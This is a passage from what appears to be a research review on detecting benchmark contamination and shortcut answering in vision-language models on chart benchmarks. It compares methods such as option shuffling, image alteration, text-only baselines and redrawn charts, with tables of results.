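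The results on commercial models were much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, so their next token matched it at only about 1% of positions. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6, datasets the models had probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the recent datasets on any of the five models, even though Xu and colleagues found more than a quarter of its sampled questions in one large web corpus. A low score in such an audit is therefore poor evidence that a model has not seen a benchmark.

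Lau and colleagues say the signal is weak partly because strong models already predict familiar prose and standard test questions almost perfectly, so extra context changes few predictions. They also say that a model's output alone cannot prove that its developer trained on particular data. Their method covers only text, and many chart questions are shorter than the 16 tokens it samples. At best it could show that a chart question's wording was familiar to the model, not that the model had been trained on the chart.

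### Shuffling the answer options

Song and colleagues built a framework called MM-Detect for vision-language models, with one test for multiple-choice questions and another for image captions. The multiple-choice test assumes that a model trained on an item may have memorised the position of the right answer. It shuffles the options so that the right answer always moves, and compares accuracy before (CR) and after (PCR):

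$$\Delta = \text{PCR} - \text{CR}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{X}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the number of items and *X* is the number that the model got right before the change and wrong after it. A clearly negative Δ suggests that much of the benchmark leaked. Song and colleagues use Φ, the share of items lost in this way, to look for individual leaked items even when Δ is near zero.

One test of the framework added 1,340 ScienceQA test questions to the instruction data of LLaVA-1.5-7B, producing three contaminated models with the questions placed early, in the middle or late in the training data. Contamination raised accuracy from 61.4% to between 69.4% and 71.5%. Shuffling the answer options made almost no difference to the clean model's accuracy but lowered that of the contaminated models by 2.1 to 3.4 points. The placement of the questions made no consistent difference.

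The test found the leak but understated its effect. The contaminated models scored 9.0 points above the clean one on average, and still led by 5.9 points after the answer options were shuffled. About two thirds of the advantage therefore didn't depend on option order. Some of that came from the content of the answers, and some probably came from practice with ScienceQA's style, as in the earlier experiment with its official training questions.

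Φ is harder to interpret because it counts losses and ignores gains. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right the first time and wrong the second on about 19% of items. Fuyu-8B, a weak open model that scored 28.2% on MMStar, had the highest Φ of the twelve models tested, 17.7%, which is about what guessing would produce.

Small values of Δ are also weak evidence. Song and colleagues call a drop of 0.2 to 1.6 points on multiple-choice questions minor leakage, but 0.2 points on the ScienceQA test sample is about three questions. The largest drop they found, 5.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is too big to be chance, but it occurred on questions from ScienceQA's training set, which developers may use. On the test set, the drop was 2.4 points, which chance could produce.

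A model's score can also drop after shuffling because the model generally prefers certain answer positions. Park and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which a model must answer correctly under every rotation of the options. The clean LLaVA lost 11.7 points on MMStar, while a copy that had trained on the test for two epochs lost only 5.1. They also made the questions easier by replacing the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. Only a clean model should gain from this, but all six contaminated LLaVA copies gained too.

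Song and colleagues applied MM-Detect to ScienceQA, MMStar and three sets of captioned images, none of which is a chart benchmark. Its shuffling test doesn't fit most chart questions. Questions in ChartQA and CharXiv are answered with a number or a short phrase, so there are no options to shuffle. The test could cover only the multiple-choice part of a benchmark such as ChartQAPro. A developer can also defeat it by shuffling the options during training, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

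### Masked captions and missing images

For captions, MM-Detect hides one important word and has the model fill it in using the image. It then translates the caption into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, and hides a word again. A model that does well only on the original wording was probably trained on it. Song and colleagues tested this by training LLaVA on 1,000 captioned images from the NoCaps validation set. The contaminated models scored 5.2 points higher than the clean model on the original captions, but only 1.1 points higher on the translated ones.

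The comparison with a reworded caption is essential because a model can often see the missing word in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-13B filled in 22% to 24% of hidden words exactly on two caption benchmarks, which would have counted as a sign of contamination under earlier tests for text models. The problem would be worse with charts, since the title, the labels and often the values appear in the image. It would be fairer to hide a value in the written summary of a chart without printed values, because the model could estimate the number from the image but not read it.

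Another test removes the image. If a question requires the picture, a model that answers correctly without it may have learned the answer in training. Song and colleagues tried this on MMStar with the language models that underlie several vision-language models. They told the models to say "I don't know" when unsure, which lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 44.8% to 25.6%. It declined 238 of 1,000 questions and got about a third of the others right. That is better than random guessing among four options, but the difference could come from clues in the wording rather than leaked answers.

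A rise in the text-only score after training would be better evidence of leakage, but measuring it requires a clean copy of the model, one not trained on the test, which an outsider seldom has. Even with a clean copy, the comparison can miss leakage. Park and colleagues' clean LLaVA scored 19.4% on MMStar without images. Three epochs of adapter training on the test raised this to 30.5%, but the score fell to 8.7% in a copy with more of its weights retrained on the test. That copy's score with images had risen by 13 points, so it had learned the test but could not use what it had learned without the images.

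### Changing the image so that the answer changes

Park and colleagues' own method changes the picture but keeps the question. They pick a different option at random as the new correct answer. GPT-4o then writes a detailed description of a picture in which that answer would be right. The image generator Flux draws the picture, and an add-on called ControlNet keeps its outlines close to the original's. Park and colleagues discarded every result that didn't have one clear answer, which left 495 of MMStar's 1,500 questions and 440 of RealWorldQA's 765.

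They flag a model as contaminated if it is less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. The method assumes that the altered questions are no harder, so a model that relies on the image should do at least as well on them. These are some of the results on MMStar:

| Model | Training on test items | Original images | Altered images | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
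| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar, adapter, 1 epoch | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar, adapter, 3 epochs | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MMStar, adapter, 1 epoch | 77.4% | 73.3% | −4.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MMStar, full language model, 3 epochs | 97.2% | 49.1% | −48.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | six benchmarks including MMStar, full language model, 3 epochs | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

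The method flagged every contaminated copy in the main experiments and neither clean model. It also flagged copies trained on reworded questions, which many text-based tests miss. The drop usually grew with the number of epochs. But when Park and colleagues retrained all of Qwen2-VL's weights on RealWorldQA, the drop was 35.7 points after one epoch, 32.3 after two and 47.1 after three.

The clean models' gains show that the altered questions are easier. In one example from Park and colleagues, a traffic sign that was small and barely legible in the original photograph is large and clear in the new one. Easier questions make the method less likely to flag clean models by mistake, but more likely to miss mild contamination. Suppose that a leak raised Qwen2-VL's score on the original images by 10 points and left its other abilities unchanged. The model would still score higher on the altered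 images (78%) than on the originals (72%), so the method would not flag it.

The margin was much smaller on RealWorldQA, where the clean Qwen2-VL gained only 0.9 points, or four questions. If the altered images had been slightly harder, the method would have flagged a clean model. Anyone applying it to a new benchmark therefore needs evidence of how hard the altered images are, and the obvious evidence is a known clean model's score. This weakens Park and colleagues' claim that the method needs no clean model.

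Contaminated copies also did much worse than clean models on the altered images. After three epochs of training on MMStar, Qwen2-VL was right on 49% of them, down from 78% before that training. Memorised answers probably explain much of this drop, but intensive training on a small set of questions can also damage a model's general ability. Park and colleagues did not include a copy trained equally hard on unrelated questions, which would separate the two effects.

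### How far the experiments resemble a real leak

In most of these experiments, the test items made up all or much of the final training data, and the model saw each one up to three times. A stray copy of a test item in a web crawl is a tiny part of the corpus, and the model later trains on much other material. Park and colleagues came closest to these conditions by mixing RealWorldQA into 665,000 instruction examples, where it made up about 0.1% of the data, and training LLaVA for one epoch.

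The resulting model scored 51.8% on the original images and 50.0% on the altered ones, while the clean model had scored 52.1% and 56.4%. Park and colleagues count this as a successful detection, but the 1.8-point drop is only eight questions out of 440 and could easily be chance. The leak also didn't raise the benchmark score. In Song and colleagues' experiment, adding ScienceQA questions to the same model's instruction data raised its score by about 9 points. The effect of a small leak evidently varies a lot between benchmarks, so a result from one can't be applied to ChartQA.

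Open-ended answers weaken the signal further. Park and colleagues asked models to describe pictures and had GPT-4o judge whether each description matched the original caption better than the caption of an altered picture. The method missed three of the four model copies that had trained for one epoch, and the largest drop after three epochs was only 4.4 points. The signal might be stronger for charts, because chart answers are easier to grade than descriptions, but they did not test any chart benchmark separately.

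They could not have used their image generator on most charts. It renders text badly, which is one reason they had to discard so many pictures, and a question about a chart with a garbled axis has no definite answer. The generator also preserves the outlines of the original image. That still allows it to change the number on a sign in a street scene, but in a bar chart the outlines of the bars are the data. Researchers who want altered charts therefore redraw them from code, which lets them change a bar and its printed value together.

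### Private answers and training cutoffs

One way to test for leakage without altering any items is to compare a model's scores on the public and private parts of a benchmark. If the two parts are equally difficult, a model that has memorised the public answers should do better on the public part. CharXiv suits this test because only its validation answers are public. The charts in both parts come from public papers, so exposure to the papers should affect both scores about equally, and a gap would point to leaked questions and answers.

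The comparison can find only large leaks. If a model's true accuracy on the reasoning questions is 80% on both parts, chance alone will often produce a gap of 2 points and occasionally one of more than 3. One part may also be harder. Models trained before CharXiv came out in June 2024 could show how large the gap is without a leak.

Researchers can make a similar comparison between items from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. For CharXiv, they could take charts from papers published after the cutoff and reuse the templates for descriptive questions. But newer items can differ from older ones in ways unrelated to leakage. Lau and colleagues name this as a limitation of their audit, which uses recent texts as the unseen comparison.

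Comparing different models by cutoff is less informative, because models with later cutoffs are usually also more capable. A cutoff before a benchmark's release does not rule out all exposure, because the source charts may have been online for years and a developer may use newer data in the later stages of training.

### The suspicion about o3 and o4-mini

In *ChartAgent*, Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues (2025) suspect that two chart benchmarks, ChartBench and ChartX, were in the training data of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. ChartBench was released in December 2023 and ChartX in February 2024, both before the models' cutoff of May 2024. The researchers used both benchmarks to evaluate their system, ChartAgent, which gives a language model tools for isolating bars, finding axes and converting positions into values.

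Kaur and colleagues give two reasons to suspect leakage. The models, o3 in particular, sometimes reached the right answer after the system had misidentified part of the chart or produced a wrong intermediate result. The models also gave answers precise to the decimal on charts whose exact values a person would find very hard to read. Kaur and colleagues call these observations preliminary but also strong evidence of possible leakage. They do not report how often either happened.

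To get a fairer comparison, Kaur and colleagues collected 125 new chart questions. They took charts without printed values from the open web and included only those whose answers were not available online. The images could still have been in a training corpus. The table compares scores on the new questions with scores on the ChartBench charts that also lack printed values.

| Model | Training cutoff | ChartBench, no printed values | New questions | Difference (points) |
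|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 36.2% | 22.0% | −14.1 |
| o3 | May 2024 | 76.6% | 62.9% | −13.6 |
| o4-mini | May 2024 | 71.7% | 69.7% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | May 2024 | 67.0% | 66.6% | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | 38.6% | 42.1% | +3.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | August 2024 | 58.3% | 67.2% | +8.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | November 2024 | 60.4% | 69.7% | +9.3 |

GPT-4o's score fell by about as much as o3's, even though GPT-4o's training cutoff is before the release of both benchmarks, so the fall in o3's score need not be a sign of leakage. o4-mini, which could also have seen the test data, did almost as well on the new charts as on the old ones. The new set has only 125 questions, which gives each score on it a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 points. These results don't show whether o3 had seen ChartBench.

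The precise decimals could come from estimation rather than leaked answers. A model that estimates a bar's height can write 43.7 as easily as 44, and the scoring accepts any number within 5% of the stored answer. Correct decimal answers are suspicious only if they match the stored values exactly more often than careful estimates would. Some evidence also suggests that o3 estimates well. On the new questions, its answers were off by 9.1% on average, the smallest error of any model used without ChartAgent's tools. GPT-5 got more answers within the 5% margin, but its average error was 24.1%.

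A right answer after wrong steps is also ambiguous evidence of leakage. The model receives the chart as well as the tools' output, so it can ignore a bad measurement and read the chart directly. ChartAgent is designed to do this when its tools fail. A model's written reasoning may also omit part of how it reached the answer.

A stronger test would compare how often a model gives the stored value to the last decimal on public charts without printed values and on new charts of the same kind. Good estimation should produce similar rates on both, whereas memorised answers should raise the rate only on the public charts.

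## How many chart questions can be answered without judging the marks?

A model that has never seen a test item can still answer it without judging the chart's marks, by guessing from the wording of the question or by reading the text printed on the chart. Researchers measure how often guessing works by removing the chart, and how often reading works by replacing the chart with a transcript of its text.

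### Answering from the question alone

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the CharXiv questions without the charts and told it to make reasonable guesses. It answered 10.8% of the reasoning questions and 19.9% of the descriptive ones correctly, compared with 47.1% and 84.5% when it had the charts. Most of its score on CharXiv therefore depended on the image, but the share varied with the type of answer. These are the results for the 1,000 reasoning questions in the validation split:

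| Type of answer | Questions | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text printed in the chart | 440 | 4.3% | 50.0% |
| Other text | 99 | 39.4% | 61.6% |
| Number printed in the chart | 232 | 5.6% | 47.8% |
| Other number | 229 | 16.2% | 34.5% |

GPT-4o guessed best when the answer was a phrase that didn't have to appear in the chart, probably because such questions have few plausible answers. The open model LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B had the charts but got only 32.3% of these questions right, less than GPT-4o got by guessing without them.

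A text-only baseline can understate how well a model could score without the chart. One in four of the descriptive questions is unanswerable, so a model that always replied that the chart lacks the information would score about 25% on them, more than GPT-4o's text-only 19.9%.

Newer models have done much better without the image on some chart questions. In *Charts Are Beyond Pixels*, Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 727 multiple-choice questions about charts drawn by a program. The questions treat a chart as a stack of layers: reference elements (such as axes), data marks, text, and dependent elements (such as legends). Layer attribution questions ask about an element's role, layer binding questions ask which elements in different layers belong together, and visibility ordering questions ask which of two overlapping elements is in front.

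Without the charts, the models' average scores over the three types fell by 10 to 26 points, but their scores on layer attribution stayed between 78% and 92%. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Attribution, with / without chart | Binding, with / without chart | Ordering, with / without chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.0% / 84.2% | 97.5% / 71.7% | 61.5% / 36.5% |
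| InternVL3-14B | 94.3% / 90.2% | 88.9% / 37.1% | 58.3% / 56.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% / 87.0% | 75.6% / 26.3% | 56.3% / 67.7% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 93.4% / 92.4% | 86.3% / 26.7% | 61.5% / 44.8% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 29.4% | 50.0% |

The high attribution scores probably come from the prompt, which defines the four layers. A model can match a legend to its layer from those definitions and the meaning of the word "legend", without seeing the chart. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 93.4% on these questions, but having the chart added less than one point, so the score is almost no evidence that it can read charts.

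InternVL3-8B scored higher without the chart on two of the three question types. On visibility ordering, the difference was 11 points, or 11 questions out of 96, which could be chance. But its score of 67.7% without the chart is further above 50% than random guessing would normally reach, so the wording or the order of the options may contain a clue.

Question format matters as much as the model. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on 540 images and their original questions from 21 benchmarks, including ChartQA. Charts and other graphics made up 120 of the images. The models answered 40% to 69% of the questions correctly with the images and only 5% to 9% without them. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 59% without charts in Zhong and colleagues' test.

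*MIRAGE* (2026) has a measure for such comparisons, the mirage-score:

$$M = \frac{\text{accuracy without the images}}{\text{accuracy with the images}}$$

The frontier models in that study had mirage-scores above 0.5 on all six benchmarks, which cover general images, video and medicine but not charts. By the same formula, GPT-4o scores 0.23 on CharXiv's reasoning questions and 0.24 on its descriptive ones. The seven models in Zhong and colleagues' test score from 0.68 to 0.86. CharXiv therefore looks much harder to answer blind than the *MIRAGE* benchmarks, although GPT-4o's age may explain some of the difference, since a newer model knows more and may guess better. The mirage-score also isn't corrected for chance. Random guessing would average 34.8% on Zhong and colleagues' questions, so a model that scored 84% with the charts would have a mirage-score of 0.41 even if it guessed at random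 without them.

### Lucky guesses and refusals

A text-only score also depends on how readily a model guesses. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred labels in scientific charts so that nobody could recover them from the rest of the figure, then asked models about the blurred parts. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases. In one chart, it replaced the blurred label "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category not in the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as good as GPT-5.2 at describing and reasoning about intact charts, but it expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases when labels were blurred.

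If the two models behaved the same way with the whole chart missing, GPT-5.2 would gain more points than Gemini 3.1 Pro by luck alone. Refusals had a similar effect in Zhong and colleagues' test, where MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave no valid answer to 114 of the 315 binding questions when it had no chart. Random guesses on those questions would have raised its score by about 11 points. Refusals may also partly explain the low scores in Singla and colleagues' test.

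Repeating the test helps separate luck from knowledge. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) is a benchmark of everyday visual judgements, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. The paper ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three times on all 522 tasks without the images and videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts.

Random guessing would produce a similar pattern. A guesser has a seven-in-eight chance of getting a two-way question right at least once in three tries, so it would need about 77 such questions to get 67 right at least once, and it would get about 10 of those right every time. A model that knew or had memorised the answers should have passed most of the 67 consistently. The same check would be easy to run on chart benchmarks, but consistent answers would not prove knowledge, since a model may just prefer "yes" or the first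 option.

### What a text-only score says about leakage

Guessable questions, known facts and memorised answers all raise the text-only score, so a high score does not show that a benchmark has leaked. GPT-4o's text-only score of 39.4% on CharXiv questions with phrase answers came from guessing or background knowledge, because its training data ended in October 2023, eight months before CharXiv came out. Text-only scores on the layer attribution questions are higher still, and Zhong and colleagues published those questions after the models they tested had been released.

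A low text-only score does not rule out leaked test data, either. One of the models that Park and colleagues deliberately trained on test questions scored lower without the images than the clean model did. A text-only test is more likely to miss a leak with chart questions because many of them are generic. A model that had memorised the answer to "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?" would still need the image to identify which chart the question was about.

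The most suspicious result would be a specific answer that the model could not have guessed or been expected to know. Suppose a question asks for a percentage from an obscure survey, and the model, without seeing the chart, gives the benchmark's stored answer to the decimal on every attempt. The model has probably seen that number before, though perhaps in the survey report and not in the benchmark. If the stored answer is wrong and the model gives the same wrong number, it can't have come from the report and probably came from the benchmark or a copy of it. A text-only average doesn't separate such cases from lucky guesses, so researchers need to look at individual answers.

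### Answering from the printed text

When a benchmark has a low text-only baseline, models need the chart to do well, but they may need only the words and numbers printed on it. Tang and colleagues tested how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer ChartQA questions from this printed text alone.

Tang and colleagues first gave the model each chart without its question and had it transcribe the text into a structured list. The list contained the title, the axis labels, the legend, any text around the chart, and the label, value and colour of each data point. They told the model to write that a value was impossible to extract if it was not printed and had to be estimated from the axis, and found that the model did this reliably. They then gave the model the list and the question, but not the image.

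The model answered 74.1% of the questions correctly without the image and 87.4% with it. A model can therefore answer most ChartQA questions correctly without comparing lengths, slopes or positions.

The 74.1% reflects more than text reading. The transcript includes colours, which are visual, and the model had to look at the layout to match each number with its bar. No run used the question alone, so some correct answers may have come from guessing, known facts or memorisation. Transcription mistakes would have lowered the score. The experiment shows that the text is enough for these questions, but not that the model ignores the bars when it has the image.

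The same procedure gave a very different result on ChartMuseum, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 15.2% from the transcripts and 61.3% with the images. Poor transcripts could have caused the low score, so Tang and colleagues also had people try to answer from the text. Even accurate and complete transcripts did not give them enough information. ChartMuseum therefore tests whether a model can judge the marks, which ChartQA mostly doesn't, and the 46-point gap is a rough measure of how much the image adds to the score.

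CharXiv falls somewhere between the two, but the type of answer isn't enough to tell where. About two thirds of its reasoning questions have answers printed in the chart. For example, if a question asks which of five methods has the steepest curve, the answer is a name in the legend, but the model has to judge the curves to pick the right one.

### Charts with and without printed values

An earlier test removed the printed values and left the rest of the chart intact. Xu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ChartBench*, drew charts from data tables with plotting software, and for some tables they made one version with the values printed on it and one without. The questions and the data are the same in both versions, so a difference in accuracy shows how much a model relied on the printed numbers. These are the results for two OpenAI models of that period:

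| Task | GPT-4V, values printed | GPT-4V, not printed | GPT-4o, values printed | GPT-4o, not printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the chart type | 92.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Check a stated value | 72.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Compare values | 67.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Judge the whole chart, such as its maximum | 72.5% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Give a number | 82.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 32.5% |
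| Average | 77.4% | 43.0% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

GPT-4V gave the right number for 82% of the charts with printed values and 15% of those without, even though the scoring accepted any answer within 5%. It was mostly copying the printed numbers and could seldom estimate a value from an axis. Accuracy on comparisons fell much less without printed values, so a model may be able to tell which of two bars is taller even when it can't estimate their values. GPT-4o did slightly better on comparisons without the printed values, but the scores suggest only about 40 questions per task, which would make the difference three questions.

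The first four tasks use a metric that makes lucky guesses rarer. For each question, the model judges a true statement and a false one separately. The two statements differ only in the value, and the false value comes from the same chart. The model gets credit only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one:

$$\text{Acc+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M(Q_i^{r}; c) \land \lnot M(Q_i^{w}; c)\big]$$

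Here *c* is the chart, *Q*ʳ is the true statement, *Q*ʷ is the false one, and *M* is the model's answer. A model that guesses at random for each statement scores 25%, and one that always answers yes scores zero. GPT-4V's 7.5% on stated values is below chance because it often gave the same answer for both statements. Across all of ChartBench's charts, it did so for 63% of the pairs in this task. The metric doesn't remove the effect of background knowledge, since a model trained on the true figure can reject the false one without using the chart.

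These gaps are for models from 2023 and 2024. In Kaur and colleagues' later evaluation, o3 scored about 40 points higher than GPT-4o on ChartBench's charts without printed values. They suspected that the lead might come from leaked answers. If it doesn't, newer models have become much better at estimating values from an axis.

### Questions that can only be answered by eye

Tang and colleagues also built a synthetic task from new charts that contained no written data, so neither memorised items nor printed values could help. A program drew between three and nine histograms, density curves, lines, scatter plots or violin plots, either side by side or overlaid. The task had thirteen questions, such as which histograms lean to the left, which line is the most volatile, or which scatter plot has the tightest clusters.

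Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the histograms fell steadily as the number of plots increased, while two computer scientists who had not helped build the task stayed close to perfect. On the other chart types, the model's accuracy either fell in the same way or levelled off at or below the human score. Part of the decline may come from guessing, because a random guess is right a third of the time with three plots and a ninth of the time with nine. But guessing can't explain the gap between the model and the people, who saw the same kinds of charts.

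Models show a similar weakness on the real charts in ChartMuseum, which labels its questions by type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 88.6% of the primarily textual questions correctly but only 50.6% of the primarily visual ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original 2025 evaluation, scored 87.8% and 53.3%. People answered 56 of 57 sampled visual questions correctly.

A benchmark of mostly textual questions can therefore hide a weakness in visual reasoning. If 90% of the questions were textual and 10% visual, a model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rates on the two types would score about 85%. With an even split, it would score about 70%.

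Some of the errors arose because the models estimated values when they could have compared the marks by eye. One ChartMuseum chart shows the number of posts about decision fatigue each year, with values printed for only a few years, including 12 for 2016. The question is how many years had 12 posts or fewer. A reader can find the answer, five, by counting the points that are no higher than the one for 2016. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to estimate the missing values, could not determine the one for 2017, and answered six. Tang and colleagues found strategy errors of this kind in 16% of the 50 Claude mistakes they examined and in 2% of 50 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models more often picked out the wrong element or misjudged a comparison.

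## Do scores hold when charts or questions are edited or replaced by hand?

Besides removing the chart to see how well a model does without it, researchers can edit the chart or replace the question and see whether the score holds. A score that holds is stronger evidence against memorisation if the edit changes the right answer. Recolouring a chart, blurring it or deleting its printed values doesn't change the answer, so a model that has memorised it can still be right. A new question or new data usually makes the memorised answer wrong.

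### New questions and new charts for old benchmarks

An early warning came in 2024, when Wang and colleagues stress-tested the older benchmarks before introducing CharXiv. They took 174 questions from the mathematics suite MathVista, about charts in DVQA, FigureQA and ChartQA, and made two altered versions. One pairs the original charts with new questions that depart from the benchmarks' templates. The other applies the original types of question to charts of similar visual complexity from scientific preprints. The team wrote the questions and answers by hand and scored every set by MathVista's rules.

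The researchers tested commercial models and open models trained on the training splits of DVQA and ChartQA. Most of the open models lost a lot of accuracy on both altered versions. SPHINX V2 dropped the most, from 63.2% on the original questions to 28.7% on the new ones (from about 110 correct answers to 50). The commercial models scored about the same on the altered versions as on the originals.

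SPHINX V2's drop is far too large to be due to chance. The commercial models' scores held steady, but that result is less certain because each set has only 174 questions, so a real loss of up to about 10 points could be missed by chance.

The new questions may also have been harder. Wang and colleagues give no human score for either altered version. The commercial models' results suggest the difference in difficulty was small, but harder questions may lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. The open models were weaker in general. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, SPHINX V2 scored 16.1% and GPT-4o scored 47.1%. The commercial models may also have trained on the same training splits, but this can't be checked because their developers keep the data secret. A better comparison would have included an open model of similar strength that had not trained on these benchmarks.

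### Training-split exposure or leaked test items?

Wang and colleagues blame exposure to the training split and do not claim that the test items leaked. The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the original score.

If SPHINX V2 had memorised the test answers, its score of 63.2% would not show that it could read new charts, even ones from DVQA. Removing the leaked items from its training data would fix this. If it had only trained on the training splits, 63.2% would be a fair estimate of its accuracy on new items of the same kind, but not on charts in general. Removing test items from the training data would then change nothing, and only a more varied test could show how well it reads charts in general.

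The stress test can't distinguish between these explanations, because scores would drop on new questions and new charts under either one. A third version could, if it used new charts from the original generating program and questions from the original templates. A model with a narrow but real skill should do as well on that version as on the original items, while a model that had memorised answers should do worse. FigureQA's scripts are public, so this version would be easy to make for at least one of the three benchmarks.

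### The modified ChartQA questions

Another test from 2024 reported even larger drops. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *EvoChart*, set aside ChartQA's complex reasoning problems and wrote 103 questions to test basic understanding of charts from its training split. They compared the results with each model's ChartQA score:

| Model | ChartQA average | 103 new questions | Difference (points) |
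|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.3% | 18.1% | −63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 45.8% | −39.9 |
| TinyChart | 83.6% | 45.8% | −37.8 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 81.4% | 52.6% | −28.8 |

The table compares scores on two different sets of charts and questions, not on the same items before and after an edit, although Huang and colleagues call the new set "Modified ChartQA". The ChartQA average covers the whole benchmark, half of which is machine-generated questions, while the new questions are all handwritten and use charts from a different split. The baseline is also uncertain. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a ChartQA accuracy of 72.5% for GPT-4o, and with that baseline the model's drop would be 27 points instead of 40.

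Questions about basic understanding can be hard. Huang and colleagues also built a larger benchmark of such questions, EvoChart-QA, with charts from 140 websites. One of their examples involves finding the longest red bar, counting three bars to its left and naming the country there. This takes several steps of visual search but no arithmetic, and a model that mainly reads printed values would do worse on it than on a typical ChartQA question. If the 103 questions are similar, their difficulty could explain the drop, but there is no human score to check this.

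GPT-4o's results suggest that the questions mattered more than the charts. It scored 49.8% on EvoChart-QA, close to its 45.8% on the new questions about ChartQA's charts. TinyChart, a small model fine-tuned on chart datasets such as ChartQA, scored 25.5% on EvoChart-QA, 20 points less than on the charts from ChartQA. Exposure to the training split would produce such a gap, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

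None of the four percentages for the new questions corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 103, so the figures need some caution. The test still shows that a model can score above 80% on ChartQA and fail many simple-sounding questions about charts from the same sources, but not how much of the ChartQA score came from memorised answers.

### Redrawing a chart without changing the answer

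In *Unraveling the Truth*, a more controlled study, Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024) redrew ChartQA test charts from the benchmark's own data tables, changing one element at a time, such as the colours, the legend or the chart type. Reviewers checked that people could still read each chart and answer the question. The researchers used a plain chart in the plotting library's default style as the control.

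The table gives results for 100 simple questions, mostly about single values, on charts with several data series.

| Model | Original chart | Redrawn, values printed | Redrawn, default style without values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 86% | 67% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 77% | 59% | 51% |
| Qwen-VL | 62% | 34% | 17% |
| CogAgent-VQA | 60% | 37% | 17% |

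GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall on redrawn charts that had the values printed on them, but it fell by about half when the values were removed. Removing the values shouldn't have affected memorised answers, so GPT-4o was probably reading most of its answers off the chart.

Qwen-VL and CogAgent-VQA lost more than 20 points when the charts were redrawn, even with the values printed. They may have depended on the look of the original charts. The redrawn charts may also have been harder, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could not reproduce some captions that were missing from ChartQA's data.

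Most other changes to the default chart moved GPT-4o's score by less than 10 points, which could be chance with 100 questions. It scored 45% with a new colour scheme, 48% with grid lines and 41% with a logarithmic scale. Stacked bars lowered its score to 28%, and horizontal stacked bars to 20%. Stacking doesn't change the answer but makes the question harder, because the reader has to subtract the value at one edge of a segment from the value at the other.

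*ChartInsights* (Wu, Yan et al., 2024) also found that GPT-4o depended on printed values. Wu and colleagues made 356 variants of 35 charts. Most changes in appearance did little harm, but removing the data labels lowered accuracy on all seven chart types. It did help on some tasks. Accuracy at spotting anomalies rose by 17.5%, perhaps because GPT-4o compared the marks when it had no numbers. The study asked thousands of questions, but they covered variants of only 35 charts, so a few unusual charts could have a large effect on the averages.

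These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. When ChartMuseum was released, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 63% overall and 53% on the primarily visual questions, which make up about half the test. According to *Chartography* (2026), a benchmark of professional charts, current frontier models score above 80% on ChartMuseum. That requires answering at least 60% of the visual questions correctly, so frontier models have improved on them.

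The training method also affects how well a model performs on redrawn charts. *Chart-RL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, on Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' 25 categories of redrawn chart. Reinforcement learning gave better results in 18 categories and worse results in two.

### Blurred charts, covered charts and misspelled questions

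Other researchers damage the image to imitate bad scans and photographs. The main difficulty is deciding how much damage is fair. Moured and colleagues based their levels on a study of 42 people, who saw charts with ten kinds of damage, including blur, warping, fading and speckle. Participants started with the most severe of ten levels and moved to milder ones until they could read the chart and answer a question about it. The easy setting is the most severe level by which at least 90% of participants had answered correctly. The middle setting is the level at which the most people first answered correctly, and the hard setting is the most severe level at which anyone answered correctly.

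The team then applied each kind of damage to the charts in ChartQA. In a separate test, they left the charts intact and altered the questions, mostly by adding spelling mistakes.

| Model | Undamaged | Easy damage | Middle damage | Hard damage | Intact chart, easy question changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% | 49.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 69.9% | 62.4% | 45.5% | 66.6% |
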